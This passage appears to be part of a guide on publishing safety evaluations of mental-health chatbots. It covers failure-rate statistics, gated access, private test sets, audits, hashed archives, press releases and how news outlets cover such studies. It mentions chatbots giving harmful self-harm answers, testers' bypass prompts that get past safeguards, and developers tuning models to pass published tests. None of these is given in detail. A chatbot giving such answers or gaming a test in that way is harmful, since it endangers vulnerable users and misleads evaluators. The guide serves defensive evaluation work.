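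A report also has to make clear what it is counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged this way. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

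These intervals don't measure how often Cedar fails in ordinary use, because the team chose the scenarios and real users don't bring them in the same proportions. Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and found three mentions of self-injury that got no crisis resources, a far lower failure rate than Ash had on test questions. Clinicians read only the conversations that an automated judge had flagged, so they may have missed some failures. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

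### What zero failures would show

Even if Cedar had given no harmful answers in 1,000 conversations, that would not have shown it was safe. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of independent trials, or 0.3% here. A chatbot that fails in 0.3% of conversations would still have about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers in 1,000.

The limit is higher if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 1.2% under a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. If all 25 runs of a scenario always came out the same, the team would in effect have only 40 trials, and the limit would be about 7%. With no failures, the team couldn't estimate the correlation from its own data, so it would have to take one from an earlier test and say so.

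Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 520 independent prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time, so passing them all is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1%, the model would pass them all 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent prompts, and none of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had that many.

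Improvements are even harder to demonstrate. By Kaur's figures, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test needs about 3,700 independent prompts for each version of a model. A developer who claims from a few hundred conversations that a repair has halved rare failures probably doesn't know whether it has.

A human red-teamer who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A test that finds no failures covers only the conditions tested, so the Cedar audit would provide no evidence about teenagers, other languages or conversations that go on for weeks.

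One reproducible failure shows that the model can give the harmful answer, a possibility that no number of passed tests can rule out.

### Gated access

Some people will still need to see the withheld text, so the evaluator has to decide how gated access will work. Guidance written for other fields helps only a little. The more useful model is a biosecurity framework, summarised in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which bases access to an AI tool on how risky the tool is. *Designating Scientific Data for Controlled Access*, from the US National Institutes of Health, is less useful because it mainly concerns the privacy of people in the data, and a simulated conversation could pass a privacy check and still be dangerous to its readers.

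For a set of test conversations, the process could work like this:

1. The applicant gives their name and employer, the question they want to answer, and the files they need to answer it. Journalists, charities and regulators can apply as well as academics.
2. A panel of three decides within 20 working days and gives written reasons for a refusal. It includes a clinician and someone from outside the team. Neither the evaluator nor the developer can refuse an applicant alone, because both may want to keep critics out.
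3. The panel grants the lowest level of access that will do. Someone checking the arithmetic needs only the ratings, and someone checking tone can use conversations with the method information removed. Only a few people need the full text, which they read on a system that blocks downloads.
4. The applicant agrees not to share the text or paste it into an AI service, and to tell the panel about any leak. They remain free to publish their conclusions, including that the evaluator was wrong.
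5. The system logs who opened which file and when. Once a year the evaluator publishes the number of applications, approvals and refusals.
6. Access ends after 90 days unless the panel renews it, and the applicant confirms that they have deleted their notes of any method information. After five years the panel decides whether anyone still needs the full text.

Small teams may find this too much work, but a university library or data archive could run it for several teams at once.

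Gated access makes it possible to check a result, but it doesn't show that anyone has. If nobody applies, the result remains unchecked. If the panel approves only friendly applicants, the result may be worse than unchecked, because it looks open to scrutiny. Gated access also can't rule out leaks, since a log won't record someone photographing a screen and no rule can undo a leak.

### Private test sets

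Publishing the scenarios makes a test easy to repeat, but it also lets a developer train its model to pass. Belli and colleagues acknowledge this risk for VERA-MH. Each test generates new conversations, which reduces the risk, but the 100 simulated users stay the same, so a developer could still tune a model to them. Belli and colleagues also warn that companies could report only their best results unless someone independent verifies the code version and settings.

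Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some test material private. The Cedar team could write 80 scenarios to the same plan, publish the safe parts of 40 and keep the other 40 private. Suppose the failure rate is about 6% on both halves in February. If in August a new version of Cedar fails in 1% of conversations on the public half but still fails in 6% on the private half, its maker has probably trained it to pass the published test. With 40 scenarios in each half, the margins of error are wide, so a smaller gap might be due to chance.

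Private scenarios become less useful with repeated use, because each run sends the messages to the developer's computers, where the company could find them. If the terms of use allow it, the team should use accounts that the developer can't easily link to the team. It should also replace some of the scenarios every few months.

Outsiders also can't tell whether private scenarios are fair. An evaluator could fill the hidden half with bizarre users whom no chatbot would handle well. Publishing clinicians' realism ratings and the plan for writing the scenarios helps, but someone independent still has to read the scenarios themselves.

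### An outside auditor

The best substitute for publishing the record is to have someone independent read all of it. The Associated Press did a limited version of this when it reviewed the *Fake Friend* recordings, and a full audit of the Cedar test would go further.

The auditor would first compare the 1,000 saved conversations with the chat history in the test accounts to check that none were missing, invented or edited. New clinicians who don't know the original ratings would then rate all 62 harmful conversations and a random 100 of the other 938. If they upheld the 62 but found three more among the 100, the team probably missed about 28 in total, and the failure rate would be nearer 9% than 6.2%. Finally, the auditor would compare every paraphrase in the paper with the original text and recalculate the figures.

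The auditor should publish a signed statement that lists any disagreements with the team and discloses who paid for the audit. If the evaluator pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so it's better to agree on the fee and the right to publish before anyone knows the results. It's better still for the evaluator and the developer to choose the auditor together, when the developer is willing.

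An audit like this can show that the paper describes the record accurately, but not that the scenarios resemble real life. An auditor who shares the team's views about what counts as harmful will probably make the same mistakes. The public also has to trust the auditor, though it's easier to trust two parties with different interests than one.

### Proving that the archive hasn't changed

An auditor may check the files a year after the test, and the evaluator could have altered them by then. To make later changes detectable, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the archive on the day the test ends. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. The auditor can later recalculate the hash and compare it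 with the published one.

A plain hash can reveal short or predictable text. If the team hashed only the severity level of one conversation, anyone could hash the four possible levels and see which result matched. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. It keeps the salt secret and hands it over only with the file. Hashing each conversation separately, with its own salt, lets the team prove that one conversation is unaltered without revealing the others. If the team loses a salt, nobody can check that conversation against its hash.

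In its programme for finding flaws in open-source software, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding before it tells the software's maintainers (*About this dashboard*, 2026). When the disclosure period ends, it normally releases the document it hashed, and anyone can check that the two match. The documents follow a fixed format because even an extra space would change the hash. A team with test transcripts needs the same care, since opening a spreadsheet and saving it again can alter the file.

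One weakness of the dashboard is that the "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company calculated or first listed the hash (Anthropic, 2026). A reader who doubts those records needs independent evidence of the date. The Cedar team could provide this by emailing its hash to the developer and a journal editor on the same day, or by depositing the hash with a public archive that dates everything it receives.

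A matching hash proves only that the file is the same one the team hashed. The team could have invented conversations or deleted inconvenient ones beforehand, and the hash would still match. The team could also hash several versions of the archive and later reveal whichever suited it. Anthropic's public list makes that harder because the company labels withdrawn hashes instead of removing them. An evaluator should do the same, and include abandoned and failed runs in the archive from the start.

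## Preparing the press release and handling what follows

The team that tested Alder and Birch now has a redacted paper and an archive that outsiders can check. Most people who hear about the results will instead read a news story, which a journalist may have written mainly from the press release. A detail the team cut from the paper can therefore come back through the release, an interview or a picture.

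A press release makes coverage much more likely. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* found that 70% of papers with a release on EurekAlert!, an American service that distributes research news, got US coverage, against 22% of papers without one. Press officers pick papers they expect to interest journalists, so the release probably explains only part of the gap. A team with a minor result could reasonably skip the release, but the Alder team has a warning to give, and without a release, reporters would write from the abstract.

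### From paper to press release to headline

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the relevant releases claimed that one thing causes another when the paper had found only a correlation. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with newer releases and found 82% and 16%. It did not find the earlier study's link between exaggerated health advice in releases and in news stories.

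Press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same topics, so these figures don't prove that the release is to blame. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine British press offices. The researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence for some releases and made irrelevant edits to others. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories from the first group and 52% from the second. The difference was small partly because most of the comparison releases were already worded carefully. When releases were grouped by their final wording instead, headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories from releases that matched it and 32% from those that didn't, but that comparison is no longer randomised.

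Careful wording didn't reduce coverage in the trial, where 55% of releases in both groups made the news. But press officers have some reason to worry that it might, since Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

Nobody seems to have tracked how often method information passes from press releases into news stories, but quotations pass easily. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, found a quotation in 99% of the British releases they studied. Only 7.5% of the British news stories had a quotation from an expert that the release hadn't supplied. The lead researcher's quotation in the release may therefore be the only expert comment that readers see.

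Limitations are more likely to get lost. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* found that 14 of 50 news reports on clinical trials mentioned any. Headlines are even harder to influence, because a sub-editor who never saw the release often writes them. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, 78 of 100 medical news headlines on the website of a German doctors' journal stated flatly that one thing caused another, but only 32 of the releases behind those 78 did.

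### One example can outlast the study

A quotation or screenshot makes sense on its own, so people copy it without the surrounding explanation. In June 2025, Stanford researchers reported a test in which a chatbot gave an unsafe answer to a question, which Futurism later reprinted. In October 2026, *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) still used the example and included it in the short description that search engines can show under a link. The example contains a detail that a news story following the reporting guidelines would leave out. By then, the model that gave the answer, GPT-4o, was no longer available in ChatGPT's consumer app, so the example was of little use as a warning about the product.

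Interviews carry the same risk, as Schoene and Canca's comments to their university's news service showed. In a milder case, Transluce's chief scientist told Axios about a friend who had shared fiction that Claude had been writing about the friend's own suicide. She gave no method information, and her story explained the problem well. But it also brought a real person into the coverage of Transluce's test, which had used only invented people.

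### What the news usually looks like

News coverage of a new test report will join existing stories about people whose mental health reportedly worsened after using a chatbot. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots (2026)*, a review from Montreal, found 71 such articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases.

| Feature | Articles |
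|---|---|
| Outcome was a death by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| Outcome was a stay in a psychiatric hospital | 12 of 61 |
| Main evidence was chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Main evidence was a police or medical report | 1 of 61 |
| Mentioned a lawsuit | 42 of 45 |
| Alarmist headline | 29 of 71 |
| Gave crisis resources | 18 of 71 |
| Acknowledged other possible explanations | 4 of 71 |

The totals vary because the researchers couldn't code every feature in every article. They classed another eight headlines as moral panic, so just over half the headlines fell into the two most heated categories. The wording about causes was more careful. "Alleged" was the most common term, and only five articles stated that a chatbot had caused the harm.

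These figures can't show how often chatbots harm people. The researchers counted articles, so a death that ten outlets covered could count ten times. They had no figure for how many people used chatbots, and didn't check the reports against medical or court records. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a death that leads to a lawsuit than about someone who felt worse for a week, or who felt better. Of the 21 articles on minors, 19 were about deaths, probably more because of which stories reach the news than because of how teenagers respond to chatbots.

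The review is more useful as a guide to journalists' habits. Three-quarters of the articles it covered gave no crisis resources, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that an outlet will add them. The articles usually used chat logs as evidence, so reporters will expect to see them.

### Two headlines for the same results

Transluce's study of 77 model variants found both improvements and remaining failures, and news outlets led with different findings. Axios ran the headline "Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk", while Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* put the failures first. Each article went on to report the other finding.

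The results support both the claim of improvement for obvious crises and the concern about requests that look like ordinary tasks, such as help with creative writing. The word "identifying" in the Axios headline is weak because Transluce measured what the models did, such as whether they encouraged suicide or helped the user reach another person. Transluce's chief scientist also told Axios that models still weren't good at noticing distress behind a task. A fairer headline would be "AI chatbots handle obvious crises better but miss less obvious ones, tests find".

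In May, Axios had chosen the opposite emphasis for Mpathic's broadly similar results, putting chatbots' struggle with subtle cues in the headline and the good news in the first sentence. Someone who saw only the two headlines might think that chatbots had improved sharply over the summer. Nix's headline in *TIME* also left out the favourable half of the study it covered, that chatbots are good at spotting distress.

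An evaluator with mixed results should put both the good and the bad in the press release's headline, because a release that stresses only one makes it easy for others to leave out the other. Developers will stress the improvement anyway, as OpenAI did when it told Axios that Transluce's report showed "encouraging progress".

### When results appear beside a death

McBain and colleagues' study of three chatbots came out on 26 August 2025. The same day, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

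Within hours, news coverage of the study had expanded to include a family's lawsuit. Associated Press' *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* (2025) opened with the study and didn't mention the lawsuit there. Hong Kong's The Standard, in *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response*, lists the first version at 21:01 local time, just after 9 a.m. in New York. The later headline, which Macau Daily Times also used for *Study says AI chatbots need to fix suicide response*, added the lawsuit. *Fortune* published the story (Ortutay, 2025) with a photograph of Altman testifying to the Senate, at a web address containing the boy's name and "wrongful death lawsuit".

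The wording about the study also became harsher, from "inconsistent" to "need to fix", although the results hadn't changed. The researchers had asked for "further refinement" and found that the chatbots generally avoided the riskiest questions.

A test report normally has no real person for a reader to identify with. A news story that combines the report with a lawsuit over a death introduces one, often with a name, an age, a photograph and a grieving family. A reader of the same age with similar troubles may identify with the person who died, and the failure rates can then seem to explain the death. McBain and colleagues' study couldn't explain a death, because the researchers asked chatbots separate questions and didn't examine anyone's conversations.

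Journalists have good reasons to connect a test result to a lawsuit. The lawsuit shows readers why the result might matter, and it can put pressure on a developer that a table of percentages wouldn't. Some stories about a single death are also careful. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a helpline before the first sentence. But it then describes a young woman's life in detail, which might lead a reader to identify with her.

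Evaluators can't stop an editor from combining the stories, but they can avoid encouraging it. The release shouldn't mention a current case or quote a bereaved family. If the team learns that a lawsuit is due on its publication day, it can move the release by a week, unless users need the warning now. If the news breaks unexpectedly, the team can send reporters one more sentence: "We tested invented users, and our results can't show what happened in this case."

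### Writing the release

The reporting guidelines cover press officers as well as journalists, as the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Media Guidelines for Reporting on Suicide* explicitly states. The suicide researchers Knipe, Hawton and colleagues (2021) gave similar advice for papers and press releases during the COVID-19 pandemic. They recommended that releases in particular include stories of people who had come through a crisis.

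IASP's *Best Practices for Medico Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media* warns that too many figures overwhelm an audience and crowd out messages about help. It also prefers actual numbers to rates. The opening needs only two results for Alder, which gave dangerous answers in 6 of 100 ordinary test conversations before the repair and in none of 300 afterwards. The next paragraph can report that Alder still fails occasionally when testers try to get past its safeguards, and that Birch's maker hasn't fixed a similar fault.

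The team's first draft might need changes like these:

| | First draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Study exposes AI "suicide coach" used by millions | Alder chatbot gave dangerous answers in 6 of 100 test conversations before repair |
| Quotation | "I felt sick. It gave him everything he needed and told him [APPROVAL OF THE PLAN]." | "In six of 100 conversations with simulated users, Alder gave information that could have helped someone harm themselves. It should have helped them reach another person. We ran 300 more after the repair and didn't see this again, though we can't rule it out." |

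The first headline makes six bad answers sound like the product's purpose. The fault in the first quotation is less obvious. The phrase "everything he needed" presents the chatbot's information as complete, which is close to having a doctor confirm that it was correct. The rewrite is duller, and some outlets may ignore it, but it puts the main limitation inside the quotation, where a busy journalist is more likely to keep it.

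### Answering requests for an example

Reporters will ask for an example, and if the team flatly refuses, they will look for one themselves, perhaps by trying to make the chatbot fail. The team should write its answers before reporters call and give them to everyone who might speak to the press.

| Question | Prepared answer |
|---|---|
| Can you give me an example? | "Yes. A simulated man who had lost his job said he was thinking about suicide. The chatbot gave him dangerous information when it should have helped him contact someone." |
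| What exactly did it say? | "I won't repeat it, because it could help someone hurt themselves. Three clinicians read the full answer, and all of them gave it our most serious rating." |
| What did you type? | "Ordinary messages from someone in distress. I can't share the wording, because it may still work on some products." |
| Could you tell me off the record? | "I'd give you the same answer." |
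| Is Alder safe now? | "It's safer. We saw no failures in 300 ordinary conversations, but it still fails occasionally when people try to get past its safeguards." |

Someone who has lived through a suicidal crisis may agree to speak alongside the researchers. Mindframe advises organisations to support such a spokesperson before, during and after an interview. The spokesperson should be free to withdraw, even on the morning of publication.

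### Briefing reporters early

Under an embargo, journalists get the material early and agree not to publish before a set time, so they can call a suicide-prevention specialist first. In Bossema and colleagues' study, stories without a quotation from an outside expert had 2.6 times the odds of exaggerating a causal claim. That may be because careful reporters are more likely to call experts, but the team can still offer the names of two specialists who have read the paper and had no part in it.

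*Communicating the gravitational-wave discoveries of the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration (2024)* describes an embargo for trusted journalists that ran from a Thursday evening to the early hours of Monday, when the preprint came out. Those 79 hours included only one full working day, and the physicists suggested a longer embargo or a different day for future announcements. The Alder team, which will also publish on a Monday (12 April 2027), could brief reporters on the Tuesday before and send the final figures on Thursday, after its last check of the chatbots.

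Embargoes sometimes fail, so the embargoed documents should contain nothing that would be dangerous if they came out early.

A few reporters will want to see the evidence, as the Associated Press did for *Fake Friend*. The team could let them read transcripts on these terms:

- The reporter reads a copy without method information or bypass prompts, on the team's screen, and takes no photographs or recordings.
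- They may describe the types of answer and their tone, but not quote from the conversation.
- They may choose conversations at random and compare them with the ratings.
- They may publish any disagreement with the team, which has no right to approve the story.

The last two terms matter because showing reporters only the worst transcript is publicity. Some newsrooms won't accept restrictions on quoting, but they can still use the public paper. The team should also tell reporters what the transcripts contain before they start reading and let them stop at any point.

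### Pictures and help information

If a release comes without a picture, an editor will find one, and it may be a stock photograph of someone in despair. Even the Montreal review's journal page shows a teenager looking at a phone in a dimly lit room. The Associated Press made a better choice when it illustrated McBain and colleagues' study with a portrait of one of the researchers in his office. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) also did better, with a picture of an anonymous woman at a desk with a phone and a cup. The Alder team could send a portrait and a simple chart, and explain in the release why it isn't supplying screenshots.

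Help information belongs in the main text of the release, directly below the opening paragraph, because editors may never look at the notes at the end. It should be a complete sentence that a journalist can paste into a story, with a separate version for each country where the team expects coverage.

### Checking a draft with a language model

Two studies from 2025 tested whether language models can judge if news articles follow WHO's guidelines. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with two human reviewers on 40 articles. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.81 to 0.87 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.73 to 0.78 for Claude Opus, which tended to be stricter.

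*The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence* (Elyoseph, Nobile and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' ratings of 120 articles, 40 each in English, Hebrew and French, with human ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters was 0.79, the same as their agreement with each other. Claude Opus 3's was 0.72, and averaging the two models' ratings raised it to 0.81. A check took about two minutes. Agreement was lowest for the English articles, perhaps because the people rating them weren't native speakers.

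These results are good for comparing many articles, but less reassuring for someone checking one release. The models' average score differed from the human score by only 0.12 points overall, but the standard deviation of the differences was 1.19. If the differences follow a bell curve, the models' score for a single article could be more than two points too high or too low on a 13-item list. A total can also match the human score when individual items are wrong. In one article that Elyospeh and colleagues describe, both models reported a mention of suicide in the headline, but both human raters said there was none. Claude also disagreed with the other three raters about whether the article blamed a single cause.

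The models in these studies are old, and current ones may do better. But neither study tested press releases, and Elyoseph and colleagues left out the two items about images. WHO's list doesn't cover prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards or statements that a chatbot's information was accurate, so a release could meet every item on it and still be dangerous.

A model can still be useful as an additional check on the draft. The team can ask it to go through the guidelines one by one and quote any words that might break them, then judge each case itself. The team should paste in only the redacted draft, and preferably use a model from a company that isn't in the study. It should check every fact before accepting an automatic rewrite, because a rewrite can drop a word like "simulated" to make a sentence smoother. The suicide-prevention specialist should read the final version.

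### Correcting coverage

The team should search for coverage several times on the first day and daily for the next week. If a story includes method information or bypass prompts, the team should phone the outlet at once. The next priority is stories that leave out help information, followed by those with incorrect figures. A headline that is just gloomier than the team would like may not be worth a complaint.

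The request should be short and include replacement wording. It should also be private, because a public complaint that quotes the dangerous passage would spread it further. If an editor refuses, a suicide-prevention organisation may have more success. Scotti Requena and colleagues describe how Mindframe's staff have given Australian journalists briefings, advice on request and follow-up support.

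Some errors in news coverage can be fixed with a one-sentence note to the editor. For example, Jordan News attributed the finding that older models reinforced delusions in up to 82% of conversations to "previous studies", but the figure came from Transluce's own tests.

News agency stories are harder to correct because copies don't all change when the original does. One Canadian site kept the Associated Press's first headline above updated text that mentioned the lawsuit. Seven months later, an American site was still showing the version that didn't mention the lawsuit in its opening. The team should contact the agency first, then any large outlet that still has the old text.

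### Old versions, search tools and chatbots

Correcting the paper may not remove the mistake, because preprint servers usually keep earlier versions public and journals may link to them, as the Montreal review's journal does. The first upload therefore needs the same checks as the final paper. If something dangerous gets through, the team should ask the server to withdraw access to that version rather than only upload a new one.

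Search engines and chatbots may also summarise the paper for people who never open it. The team controls some of the material these summaries draw on, including the web page's short description, image descriptions and link preview. These need the same redaction as the paper.

About a week after publication, the team could ask several chatbots and search tools what the study found. It should check whether they give the right failure rate, mention the repair and avoid adding information about suicide or self-harm methods. If one adds dangerous detail, the team should report this privately as a new failure to the company that runs it. Redacting the paper can't prevent this, because a chatbot may get the information from other sources.

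### Requests from courts and regulators

A family's lawyer, a developer or a regulator may ask for the full transcripts. The team should contact its institution's lawyers straight away and stop any planned deletion of the requested files. The team can first offer the ratings and redacted conversations, which may be enough.

If a court needs the full text, the team's lawyer can ask for an order that keeps it out of the public file. The Montreal researchers point out that journalists report from the complaints and chat transcripts in lawsuits, so a transcript that the team withheld from its paper could become a court exhibit and end up in a newspaper. Before sending material to a regulator, the team should ask whether freedom-of-information law could force its release.

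The team should also keep its evidence separate from the legal argument. The team can explain how often Alder failed and under what conditions, but it can't establish from those results alone what a particular user saw or why they died.

### Releasing withheld material later

Different parts of the record can be published at different times. Ratings are usually safe to publish from the start, and safe conversations can follow once someone has checked them. Bypass prompts should stay private until they have failed on every affected product in at least two rounds of tests, several months apart, and the companies have withdrawn the older versions. If the prompts also work on an open-weight model, they may have to stay private permanently.

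Even then, the team should ask what publication would add. Old prompts could help researchers see whether the original test was realistic, but they could also give someone ideas for new prompts. Gated access may be just as useful to researchers. The team could also share its testing software so that others can run new tests without the old conversations. According to Axios, Transluce planned to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

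Public releases should never include information about suicide or self-harm methods. The Alder team could review its other withheld files every six months and post its decisions on the paper's web page, with a reason for each file it continues to withhold.
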